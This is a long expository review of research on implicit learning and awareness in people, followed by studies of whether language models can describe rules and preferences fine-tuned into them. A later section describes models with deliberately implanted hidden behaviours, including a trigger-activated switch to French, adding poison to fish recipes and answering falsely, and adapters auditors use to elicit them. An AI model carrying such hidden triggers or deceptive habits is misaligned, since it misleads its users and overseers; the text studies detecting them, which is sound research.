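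There is good evidence that people do use fragments. In Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), participants who had seen only pairs of letters from the grammatical strings sorted whole strings about as well as those who had studied whole strings. People were also conscious of the pairs. When participants who had studied whole strings rated how familiar various pairs were, they placed only 3 of 25 old pairs below any new one. In Reber's own later work with Allen, when participants explained their judgements, they most often mentioned a permissible or forbidden pair, especially at the start of a string.

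Knowledge of fragments may not be the whole explanation. People who have studied strings of letters can do slightly better than chance with sequences of musical tones that follow the same grammar, even though knowing a pair of letters doesn't help with tones. In one such study the gain was about five percentage points. Shanks and St. John suggest that a few simple patterns, such as the first two symbols always being different, would be enough to produce it, and that people could probably report these patterns if asked. This is a plausible guess, but someone would have to ask them to test it.

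People sometimes act on a conscious belief that is false. In experiments from the 1950s, participants said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after each plural noun. The participants began to say more plurals, apparently without knowing why. In 1961 Dulany showed that they believed the experimenter approved when they stayed on a topic. Someone who hears "umhmm" after "emeralds" and stays on the topic may well say "rubies", another plural. The experimenters had scored these participants as unaware because they did not mention plurals. An examiner makes the same mistake by asking the till model about shoppers when the model relies on the first digit of the price.

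The sequence of lights had a similar flaw. With the four places labelled A to D, the order was DBCACBDCBA, in which B and C each appear three times and A and D twice. A participant could therefore get faster by preparing for B and C, without learning any of the order. Shanks and other colleagues repeated the experiment in 1994 with a control group whose lights had the same frequencies but no fixed order. Participants who could not report the sequence did not speed up measurably more than this group, so they may have had no knowledge of the order to report.

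### Making the report test sensitive enough

The second requirement, the sensitivity criterion, is that a test of awareness must detect all the conscious knowledge that could be helping performance, or at least as much of it as the performance test does. Otherwise a person may do well on the performance test and badly on the awareness test because the awareness test is harder, just as most people recognise more capital cities than they can list.

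Open questions are particularly likely to miss what a participant consciously knows. During the reaction time task, the screen, the keys and the previous light can jog her memory, but she has none of these cues in the interview afterwards. She may also not mention fragments of the sequence that she remembers, because she thinks the experimenter wants a rule.

Shanks and St. John recommend that the two tests differ in little more than their instructions. In one such test, the participant sees the same lights and uses the same keys, but predicts where the next light will appear. In the 1994 experiment, people who had reported nothing about the sequence got an average of 5.7 of their first ten predictions right, compared with 2.7 for newcomers.

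Motivation also affects how well people recognize what they have learned. Perruchet describes a 1994 experiment in which participants could not tell old sequences from new ones. When Shanks and Johnstone repeated it in 1999 and paid people extra for each correct answer, recognition was very good.

Participants who are tested only at the end of an experiment may have forgotten what they knew while learning, but asking them during the learning draws their attention to what the experimenter hopes they will not notice. Baeyens and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures, in which a neutral picture came before one they liked, disliked or felt neutral about. After the experiment, participants seemed to be aware of 18% of the pairings, compared with 77% in a group that had also stated their expectations during the learning.

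### Why small studies rarely find awareness

Contextual cueing looks like a better case for unconscious learning, because people taking the recognition test see the displays themselves and don't have to state a rule. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) collected 73 studies of contextual cueing, which included 181 statistical analyses of awareness tests. In 78.5% of these analyses, results did not differ significantly from chance, and researchers usually concluded that the participants were unaware.

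But the other 21.5% were significant, when only about 5% should have been if nobody had been aware of anything. Vadillo and colleagues could calculate the effect size for 96 of the analyses, and the pooled average was 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The typical study had 16 participants.

Suppose people's recognition scores average 3.1 percentage points above chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points from person to person (an effect size of 0.31). In a study of 16 people, the average score then has a standard error of 10/√16 = 2.5 points. To be significant at the 5% level, it has to be about 2.13 standard errors, or 5.3 points, above chance. That is 2.2 points higher than the true average, and by exact calculation the study has about a 21% chance of reaching it.

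This chance of detecting a real effect is the study's power. With a power of 21%, 79 out of 100 studies would find no significant awareness, even though the awareness is real in all of them. A researcher who runs three such studies has about an even chance of getting three null results, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. She would need 84 participants to raise the power to 80%. The standard error would then be 1.1 points, and an average of 2.2 points above chance would be statistically significant.

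The predicted 21% is almost exactly the share of significant results in the literature. Journals probably had little reason to prefer significant results, because in this field a null result on awareness is the more interesting finding. Significant results were also more common in studies with more test trials, whereas a bias towards publishing chance findings would have favoured small, noisy studies. When Vadillo and colleagues removed every individually significant result, the remaining studies still had a pooled effect of 0.16.

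People appear to learn only a few of the displays, which could explain why such weak recognition goes with a large and reliable gain in speed. Someone who knows two of the 12 repeated displays for certain and guesses on the other ten will say yes to about seven of the 12, or 58%, and to 50% of the new ones. A test with 24 questions can easily miss that difference, while the search task averages hundreds of response times.

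Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the learning was conscious, but a pooled average cannot establish this, because it could come from a mix of participants who recognised displays and others who did not. The average may also be too high, since authors were less likely to report full statistics when they found no effect. In a Bayesian reanalysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, most of the tests gave slight evidence of no awareness, but none gave strong evidence. The null results were mostly too imprecise to support the claims researchers had based on them.

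### Choosing the unaware participants afterwards

One apparent solution is to look only at participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. If these people still show the learning effect, they seem to have learned without awareness. Clark and Squire used a version of this method in a widely cited study, in which a tone or a burst of noise came before a puff of air to the eye. They classed people as unaware if they correctly answered no more than 12 of 17 questions about the timing, and found that these people had still learned to blink at the right signal.

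Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains why this fails. Every test score depends partly on luck. Some people who score at chance know nothing, but others know a little and guessed badly. Their bad luck does not carry over to the other test, so as a group they will do better there. This is called regression to the mean.

If one measures both scores in standard deviations from their averages, the rule is

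expected performance = r × awareness,

where r is the correlation between the two scores. The weaker the correlation, the closer the selected group will come to average performance.

Vadillo and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 simulated participants. Each one had a single quantity of knowledge, s, which was 1 on average and varied with a standard deviation of 1. It determined both scores:

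- gain in search speed (in milliseconds) = 100s + 30 × noise
- awareness score = 0.3s + separate noise

The simulated participants gained 100 milliseconds on average, and those with an awareness score of zero or less still gained about 70. This follows from the formula. The low scorers are about one standard deviation below average in awareness, and the correlation is about 0.27, so their gain should be about 0.27 standard deviations below average. One standard deviation is 104 milliseconds, so their gain should be about 28 milliseconds below average, or 72. These "unaware" participants appear to have learned unconsciously, although the simulation contains no unconscious knowledge.

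### Comparing speed and recognition on one scale

A gain of 50 milliseconds can't be compared directly with a recognition rate of 39% against 35%, because the two are in different units, even though the first looks substantial and the second negligible. Meyen and colleagues illustrate this with newborn babies. Boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average, and anyone who weighs enough babies will find the difference. But individual weights vary by about 400 grams, so someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time. Both tasks use the same information, so the difference in results doesn't show that the scales detect something the guesser is unaware of.

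To compare search times with answers on the recognition test, Meyen and colleagues converted the times into guesses. If a participant found the T faster than her own median time, they counted this as a guess that the display was repeated, and if she was slower, as a guess that it was new. They scored both the guesses and the recognition answers with d′, which is zero at chance. For studies without trial-by-trial data, they estimated d′ for the guesses from the published statistics.

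In Chun and Jiang's experiment, search times scored 0.24 and recognition scored 0.11. With 14 participants, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.55. Meyen and colleagues chose assumptions that favoured an advantage for search times, but 19 of 20 studies had no condition in which search times scored reliably higher than recognition. The other study showed that advantage in half of its conditions.

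Defenders of unconscious learning therefore cannot use the gain in speed alone as evidence that people know more than they recognise. But equal scores do not show that one memory produces both the gain in speed and the recognition, or that the recognition is conscious.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Dienes and Berry accept much of this criticism. They think that when experimenters ask for the right information in the right way, people can usually provide it. They describe knowledge as below an objective threshold if the person does no better than chance on a direct test of it. They found no convincing evidence of such knowledge in artificial grammar experiments with letters or in the sugar factory task.

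They propose a subjective threshold instead. Knowledge is below this threshold if a person has it but does not know that she has it. There are two common tests for this, and in both she rates her confidence after each answer. Under the guessing criterion, her knowledge is implicit if she does better than chance on the answers she calls guesses. Under the zero-correlation criterion, it is implicit if she is no more confident when she is right than when she is wrong.

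Chan (1992) found that people who had memorised strings sorted them as accurately as people who had searched for rules, but were much worse at telling when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.20 for the memorisers and 0.54 for the rule-searchers. Dienes and colleagues (1995) found that participants did substantially better than chance even when they believed they were guessing. Producing random numbers at the same time made participants less accurate, but only on answers in which they had some confidence. Dienes and Berry take this as a sign that the subjective threshold separates two kinds of knowledge that behave differently.

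These measures have the same weakness as the older ones, because they also depend on finding no effect. Perruchet reports that Tunney and Shanks first confirmed a zero correlation between confidence and accuracy with a scale from 50 to 100. But when people chose between only two levels of confidence, they were consistently more confident in their correct answers. Perruchet knew of no procedure that reliably met either criterion.

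Confidence is also about the answer, not the reason for it. Dienes and Berry acknowledge that if an English speaker is certain that "a red big bus" sounds wrong, her judgement is explicit by the subjective criteria even if she cannot state the rule.

The critics' recognition tests may also pick up unconscious learning, since a string can seem familiar simply because it is easy to read. In an experiment by Buchner, strings emerged gradually from visual noise, and people identified grammatical ones about 200 milliseconds sooner than ungrammatical ones. If someone says "I have seen this before" because of that ease, her correct answer may depend on a process she is unaware of. Shanks and St. John reply that rejecting recognition tests for this reason leaves only verbal reports, which are too insensitive to establish unconscious learning. Perruchet notes that some researchers consider the problem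 unsolvable.

He is more confident in a narrower claim, that people can be influenced by what they have learned without intending to use it. Adults usually draw a circle clockwise if they start near the bottom and anticlockwise if they start near the top. Vinter and Perruchet (2000) had people practise the opposite pairing, which changed how they drew on their own for a long time afterwards. Even someone who had noticed the pattern during practice had no reason to keep following it.

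### Why dissociations do not prove separate stores

In the sugar factory task, practice improved people's control of the factory but not their answers on the questionnaire. This is a single dissociation, in which something changes one ability but not another. The questionnaire may just be a harder or less sensitive test of the same knowledge, so the result does not require two stores of knowledge.

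Berry and Broadbent also found the reverse when they gave people a detailed explanation of how the system worked. Questionnaire scores rose, but control did not improve. Together, the two results form a double dissociation. A difference in sensitivity can't account for both, because if control were the more sensitive test, explaining the system should have improved control too. Researchers have therefore often treated double dissociations as evidence of separate systems.

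The inference still fails, because two tasks can use the same memory store through different routes. A pianist with a sore throat can play a tune but not sing it. If he recovers and then breaks a finger, he can sing it but not play it. He may have a single memory of the tune throughout.

People may also have two kinds of knowledge, both conscious. Shanks and St. John suggest that practice in the factory teaches people what to do in particular situations, while the explanation teaches them a general rule. In that case, neither kind would help much on the test that relies on the other. Marescaux and colleagues (1989) tested this by asking people how many workers they would need in specific situations, such as after employing 400 workers and producing 8,000 tons. People did better on situations they had met in their own session than on invented ones, as one would expect if they had built up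 a table of cases.

People who rely on such a table can manage the factory better and still score lower on the questionnaire, because someone who reaches the target quickly and stays there sees fewer situations than someone who struggles. Buchner, Funke and Berry found in 1995 that people who had met more kinds of situation controlled the factory worse but did better on the questionnaire. The two scores could move in opposite directions even if both abilities depend on memory for individual turns.

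Knowlton and colleagues (1992) found another well-known dissociation in patients with amnesia, who sorted grammatical from ungrammatical strings nearly as well as other people (63% against 67%) but were clearly worse at recognising strings they had studied (62% against 72%). This fits the idea of two memory systems, but it might also fit a single weakened system if sorting can use faint traces of many strings at once and recognition needs a clear trace of a particular string.

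Stronger evidence would come from a condition that helps one kind of learning and harms the other. Hayes and Broadbent (1988) reported one, but Green and Shanks (1993) repeated the experiment and did not find the same reversal. Participants chose how friendly to be, on a 12-step scale, to a simulated person, who responded two steps less warmly than they had, give or take one step. In a harder version, the response depended on the participant's previous choice instead of the current one. Partway through, the rule changed from two steps less friendly to two steps more. In the 1988 study, people normally coped with this change better in the easier version, but if they had to generate random letters or digits at the same time, they coped better in the harder one.

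### Testing a model instead of a person

Researchers have since given artificial grammars to language models, where several of the problems above are much easier to handle. An examiner can save a copy of the model at any point in its training, question the copy, and let the original continue. The questions then cannot affect what the original learns, whereas they drew the attention of Baeyens's participants to the regularity. The saved copy also loses no knowledge before it is questioned. The examiner can ask every question from the same saved state, so earlier questions do not affect later answers.

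Statistical power is also less of a problem with models. If a person guesses on 24 yes-or-no questions, their score has a standard error of about ten percentage points, which would hide almost any weak knowledge. A model can answer 10,000 questions, which reduces the standard error to half a point. The questions must be different enough for this precision to hold, since 10,000 rewordings of one question mostly show how the model handles that question. The precision also applies only to the model tested. For a claim about language models in general, or even about one training method, each separately trained model counts as roughly one participant.

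The information criterion applies unchanged to models. If a model sorts strings by their fragments, asking it for the grammar would reveal as little as it did with Reber's participants. The sensitivity criterion also applies, and an examiner can meet it more exactly with a model than a psychologist can with people, because the examiner can use the same text for both tests and change only the final instruction.

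Regression to the mean can still mislead an examiner who selects models for their low scores. Suppose he trains 50 models on a rule, gives each a short, noisy test of whether it can state the rule, and studies the 20 with the lowest scores. Some of those 20 will have scored badly by chance, so their good performance on the task will not show that they can use a rule they cannot state. He can avoid this mistake by retesting the 20 with new questions before drawing any conclusion.

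Awareness has no agreed counterpart in a model. Psychologists care whether people can report what they have learned because a report is the usual sign that someone is conscious of something, but a model's statements are not generally accepted as such a sign. Confidence ratings are also hard to apply to models because there are two possible measures of a model's confidence. One is the probability it gives to its answer, which an examiner can read directly, and the other is the confidence it states in words when asked. The two can disagree, and there is no accepted way to decide which, if either, corresponds to a person's sense that she is only guessing.

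## Asking models for rules that experimenters trained into them

An examiner who questions the till model has to guess which regularity its forecasts rely on. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a rule themselves and fine-tuning a model on examples that follow the rule without stating it. They then know what a correct statement of the rule would be, which satisfies much of the information criterion from the experiments on people. They can also choose a rule that general knowledge would not suggest, such as a strong preference for low ceilings.

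A model may learn a slightly different rule from the one the researchers intended. If it then describes the rule it learned, its answer will be correct about its own behaviour even though it doesn't match the intended rule.

### Rules about strings of words

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built a set of tests called ArticulateRules. They did most of the work by June 2023, with the models of that time. Each problem shows a model some strings of five words or digits, labelled true or false according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The model must then label a new string, choose between two descriptions of the rule, or state the rule in its own words.

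The researchers altered the test strings to find out which rule a model was following. For example, if the rule is "contains the word 'paris'", they might change "paris" to "parisian". A model that looks for those five letters anywhere in the string will then give the wrong label.

GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, followed few of the 29 kinds of rule until the researchers fine-tuned it. They kept the ten kinds that it then handled perfectly and trained it further on altered strings. Its accuracy after this training was over 90% on all ten, for both ordinary and altered strings, but that did not guarantee that it had learned exactly the intended rules. When the researchers left one type of alteration, added text formatting, out of the training, accuracy on strings altered that way stayed above 90% for only three of the ten kinds of rule.

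When asked to state the rules in its own words, the fine-tuned GPT-3 got none of 200 right, even though its prompt included the labelled strings. A statement that differed from the intended rule still counted as correct if it fitted the model's behaviour. When choosing between two descriptions, GPT-3 beat chance on about half of the rules. The researchers then trained it on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored zero on seven of the ten rules when answering freely, but beat chance on nine in multiple choice.

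GPT-4 did much better without any fine-tuning. It stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3 without fine-tuning, and always chose the right description. These figures cover only the three kinds of rule that each model classified best. GPT-4 could also have worked out the rule from the labelled strings, as a person would, without drawing on whatever process produced its labels.

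Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, show that a model's stated rule can match its own behaviour much better than it matches the hidden rule it is meant to find. They gave GPT-4 sets of coloured shapes, labelled according to a hidden rule, and asked it to state the rule and label more shapes. For rules built from words like "and", "or" and "not", its stated rule agreed with 96.3% of its own labels. But by the end of the task, it had found the hidden rule, or an equivalent one, in only 44.1% of cases. One hidden rule was "if it is a circle, it is blue", which accepts blue circles and everything that is not a circle. GPT-4 answered "rectangle or triangle", which wrongly leaves out the blue circles but fits 93% of the examples.

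Someone who compared GPT-4's answers only with the true rule would have attributed more than half of them to poor self-knowledge, when the model had mostly failed to find the rule. The 96.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 had to explain its rule before labeling the shapes and may simply have followed its explanation.

Models that state rules better also tend to act on them better, but the correlation is moderate. In a set of text games, *Hero's Journey* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.54 between the two abilities across models and tasks, compared with 0.85 in people.

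### Naming a hidden city

A stricter test removes the examples from the prompt, so the model must rely on what it learned in training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with code names like "City 50337". One example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, but no single example reveals that City 50337 is Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not just pick a near neighbour.

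When the researchers asked which city it was, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer to pick a typical food of the hidden city, giving the correct option a probability of 57% when the other options were foods from neighbouring countries. The researchers did not let the models write out any reasoning first.

Other models learned arithmetic functions from pairs of numbers. A model might see many inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, such as 19 and 6, and then have to write a definition of the function, which here divides by three and rounds down. Models could define most of the simple functions but struggled with those that both multiply and add. A model might answer "x + 14" regardless of its training, so the researchers also measured how often it gave each definition when they asked about a different function. Models gave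 the correct definitions more often than this baseline.

Models trained on single coin flips learned something about how biased each coin was. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often gave the wrong bias, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had seen in 22 of 24 cases. Testing only the model's top answer would have missed most of this.

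These models' answers don't show that they could describe their own behaviour, which Sherburn's models could not do. "What is City 50337?" is a question about a place, so the model can answer it without knowing anything about how it predicts distances, and the invented name gives it something to attach the answer to. Treutlein and colleagues also tried a version without names, in which they trained models on a mixture of two functions, such as "subtract one" and "multiply by three", and asked the models which functions they had been using. The models had learned the task almost perfectly, but they did only somewhat better than the baseline at picking out the two functions, even in multiple choice.

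### Reporting random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about the choices they themselves made. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. For each attribute they drew a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always preferred the option with the higher total of

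weight × attribute value,

with each value scaled by the range of that attribute.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for size and −60 for ceiling height, and two condos are otherwise equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first has a size of 0.7 and a ceiling height of 0.9, so it scores 56 − 54 = 2 points. The second has a size of 0.4 and a ceiling height of 0.2, so it scores 32 − 12 = 20 points, and Macbeth chooses it.

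The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character, without showing them any weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained them. These learned weights correlated with the random targets at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had largely worked.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation, so the reports were informative but often far off. The models could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because those choices were not in the conversation. They also could not have relied on common sense about condos, because the original models, which had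 not learned the preferences, showed correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 when asked the same questions.

The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for 100 new characters. The models had never learned preferences for these characters, so they chose according to their ordinary assumptions about such people. For GPT-4o, this correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The best published result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

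Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose condos with low ceilings may, as a side effect, train it to report a negative weight for ceiling height when asked. The report would then be accurate without depending on the process that makes the choices. Training a model to report on its behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studied habits from ordinary training, found that after one model was trained to report, its reports partly described how it had behaved before.

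### Choices first, accurate reports later

OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-4o, so outside researchers cannot look for the process behind its reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose weights are public. They kept each model's original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes the model's behaviour. They saved copies during training and tested each on both choosing and reporting.

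In their main run with the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, choices came well before accurate reports:

| Training step | Match between choices and target weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations, and those in the last column measure how faithful the reports are. From the first copy to the second, the model became slightly better at choosing and far better at describing how it chose, although no training example asked it for a description. Testing at step 1,000 would have shown a clear gap between how well it chose and how well it described its choices, but more training of the same kind removed that gap.

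Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became accurate in this way. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers cannot explain. Before being trained on random preferences, all but the smallest model gave somewhat faithful reports, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their descriptions. The training broke this agreement, which began to return only in the largest model.

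The delay may be specific to Qwen3 and to the way the researchers asked. Google's Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights either learned to choose and report at the same time or never reported well. When the researchers let the large Qwen3 model write out its reasoning before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse, but they tested this on only one training run. If the result holds, the model at step 1,000 already had enough information to describe its preferences but could not do so when it had to answer immediately.

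### Where the network stores the preference

Atkinson and colleagues think that accurate reporting depends on where in the network the preference is. A model processes text through its layers in order, so what a late layer adds cannot affect an earlier one in the same pass. Suppose the model already has machinery around the middle of the network for putting preferences into words. A preference that enters before that point can affect both choices and reports. One that enters later cannot affect the report, though it may still affect the choice.

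The experimenters first removed the adapter one layer at a time and noted when the model's behaviour changed. The change came five or six layers earlier in the copy that reported accurately than in the copy that did not, so the preference had apparently moved towards the start of the network. An accurate adapter for the large Gemma model also relied on early layers.

The researchers ran a more direct test by controlling where the model could store the preference. They used the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, whose reports had been inaccurate when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate, and its choices still matched the targets at 0.75 or better. When they froze the early layers and trained only the later ones, its reports were unrelated to its choices or contradicted them, so training fewer weights was not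 enough by itself to produce the improvement.

The same account might explain why written reasoning helps. Every word the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a preference stored in a late layer could influence the reasoning and reach earlier layers through the written words. Nobody has tested this. The researchers also don't know why the preference moves to earlier layers during training.

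Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether choices and reports rely on the same parts of the network, a check that Sherburn and colleagues had suggested in 2024. For each of 32 new characters, they added a much smaller adapter to each of the accurate and inaccurate copies of the large model and trained it on that character's choices. They then used a method called attribution patching to estimate how much each part of the adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports.

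They compared the two sets of scores using cosine similarity. It is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions, as when two parts score 4 and 1 for choices and 8 and 2 for reports. It is 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, as when one part matters only for choices and the other only for reports. The average was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, layer 38 was the most important for both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 was still the most important for reports, but the most important for choices was layer 49, which comes too late to affect layer 38.

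Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervention. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect. This is close to the common cause that Davies's criterion requires, but here the cause underlies both a behaviour and the description of that behaviour.

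One weakness of this comparison is that all 32 accurate models build on one copy of the large model and all 32 inaccurate ones on another, so in one respect it compares two models rather than 64. The copies also differ in how long they trained, and some other effect of longer training might make their parts overlap more. The early copy reported some characters' preferences more accurately than others, which allows a test within that copy that avoids this problem. In that test, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was only 0.197, barely distinguishable from zero.

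The method cannot yet determine whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Some accurate models had low similarity scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models might report correctly through an unrelated process. In that case, their reports might stop being accurate if their preferences changed.

### Five banned ingredients

How an examiner asks can matter even more than it did for the large Qwen3 model. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitation. Agarwal fine-tuned it on the model's own recipes after a program had replaced the banned ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. Another version learned by trial and error, with a reward for each banned ingredient it left out. Neither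 version was told about a ban during training.

Agarwal then asked about 100 new dishes in several ways:

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five when choosing ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Lists banned ingredients that a chef would use and it would avoid (average, out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one banned ingredient that a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
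| Names at least one as avoided, after the prompt mentions its training | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The trained models complied with the ban but almost never listed what it covered. They did worse than the untrained model, which had no ban to report. After training, the models also stopped naming garlic or butter in answer to the chef question, which asked what somebody else would cook. They seem to have learned to avoid the words in any context, which would explain why they rarely used them to describe the ban. Of the five explanations for the till model's wrong answer, this is closest to suppression.

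The listing score also makes the models look worse than they are. They had to name the ingredients a traditional chef would add to a given dish, and few dishes call for all five, so a perfect answer would usually score below 5.

A higher score also doesn't mean more self-knowledge, because a model that freely names common ingredients will name some banned ones by chance. Agarwal tried to teach the model to avoid the ingredients itself but still mention them when discussing a chef. The training failed, and the model went back to using them, complying for only 3% of dishes. Yet this version got the highest listing score, 0.76, and matched the untrained model's 65% on the question that mentioned training.

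The model did much better when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use and compared the reply with the recipe it then wrote. In 87.8% of cases, the reply correctly predicted whether the recipe would include a given banned ingredient. This suggests that the model can predict its own choices well, although it cannot list the rule behind them.

However, listing the ban requires the model to produce words that its training discouraged, while predicting its recipe only requires leaving them out again, which it would do even if it knew of no rule. The 87.8% is therefore good evidence that the model's short answers agree with its recipes, but weak evidence that it knows anything about its training.

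Agarwal also looked for the ban in the network's activations. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from activations, used the model's state just before it wrote a recipe to predict which ingredients it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. However, some omissions could be guessed without looking at the network, since heavy cream was missing from 94% of the recipes. Always guessing the more common answer for each ingredient is right 77.4% of the time, so the probe's advantage was 6.4 percentage points.

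That advantage came from soy sauce and sugar, the ingredients whose use varies most from dish to dish. The probe may have detected only the kind of dish the model was about to describe, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe, for example, has no soy sauce even without a ban.

Garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes that Agarwal used to score the probes and the model's predictions, but the paper also reports that the trained models left out all five ingredients in about 94% or more of recipes. The two figures cannot both be true of the same recipes. Agarwal does not explain the difference, so it is unclear whether the 87.8% comes from a model that was obeying the ban.

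The study is small, with one model, five ingredients and a single wording for each question, and the probe results come from one training run. The study's most secure findings are that questions which seem to test the same knowledge can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model has it, and that an untrained model is needed to show how well a model can score by chance.

### Training a model to describe what it learned

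If a model cannot report a rule, researchers can try to teach it to do so. Agarwal added 20 question-and-answer examples, about 2% of the training data, that named all five banned ingredients, but the listing score stayed at 0.16.

Other methods aim to work for any behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter on many models, each with a different behaviour implanted by researchers, so that every model describes its own. An auditor can then add the adapter to a new model and ask the model what it has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a separate adapter for each model they examine.

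The experimenters run the fine-tuned model on its fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary prompts, and record its activations just before it replies. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction that should represent the learned behaviour. They then train an adapter to keep the activations pointing that way while the model answers general questions that don't mention the behaviour, such as whether anything about its replies is unusual. Another part of the training keeps the answers in plain English, because a model that has learned to switch to French might otherwise answer in French instead of mentioning the habit.

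Kutsyk and Zieliński tested both methods on seven versions of a Qwen3 model, each with a different hidden behaviour, and on a control version with none. One version replied in French whenever a rare marker appeared in the prompt, and another added poison to some fish recipes. A question counted as a success if at least one of five answers described the behaviour. Their method succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the earlier one. It also produced fewer false reports, which were confident descriptions of some other behaviour (29% of answers, compared with 59%). The earlier method was especially inconsistent, succeeding on every question for one behaviour involving French and on none for another.

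The 66% figure overstates how useful the answers would be to an auditor. If each answer independently had a 20% chance of being right, about 67% of questions would have at least one right answer among five. The auditor would still have to identify the right answer without already knowing the behaviour.

The researchers use the fine-tuning data to find the direction, so the model's reports might reflect only that data. To check this, they trained adapters for copies of the French-switching model from different stages of its training. At most 8% of questions elicited the rule when the model had barely learned to switch, compared with more than half once it switched reliably. The reports therefore depend on what the model has learned as well as on the data.

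Some reports also described behavior beyond what the training data covered. A model trained to give false answers to trivia questions had become more untruthful in general, and with the adapter it often described this wider tendency. An automatic judge counted such general reports in 420 of 500 answers, but that number is probably much too high, because independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's decisions of this kind.

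The success of these adapters suggests that the original model's activations already contained the information, but that the model lacked a connection from them to its answers. Because the adapters change the model, their success does not mean that the original could have described itself.

### Using the description as an instruction

In all these experiments, someone has to judge whether the model's free-form description is close enough to its behaviour. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead give the description to the model as an instruction and measure whether this produces the same behaviour.

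Researchers began by teaching Gemma 3, a model with about 4 billion weights, a new word. They adjusted only the numbers in the word's embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training prompts used the word to describe the kind of answer wanted, and the training replies all shared a trait, such as being a single sentence long. The researchers then asked Gemma a dozen questions about what the word meant. A stronger model combined Gemma's answers into one instruction, which the researchers put in the prompts in place of the word.

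They scored each instruction by the share of the gap it closed:

(result with instruction − ordinary result) / (result in training examples − ordinary result).

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2, so an instruction that brought the average down to 1.2 would close 100% of the gap. Across seven behaviours, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average and the model's descriptions closed 83%. For one behaviour, using the word "like" unusually often, the new word closed the whole gap but the description closed only 32%, so the model had the habit but could not describe it well enough to reproduce it.

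The test can accept descriptions that a human judge would mark as mistakes. When asked for synonyms of its new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. The synonym also worked on Gemini, a larger Google model that had never seen the new word.

A good score can also mislead. For a word that made the model give wrong answers, the description scored 127%, better than the training examples. But it included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters, among other things. Such replies are wrong, and the score measured only how wrong the answers were. To distinguish them from the trained behavior, the researchers would also have to compare other features, such as whether the replies were still complete sentences.

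The same test would work for the till model. An examiner could give the model's statement about prices to a copy that never saw the grocer's records, then ask the copy for forecasts at 3.00 and 2.99. If the statement is that one cent makes no difference, the copy's forecasts should show no jump between the two prices. The examiner would not need to decide what counts as a good description of how shoppers behave.

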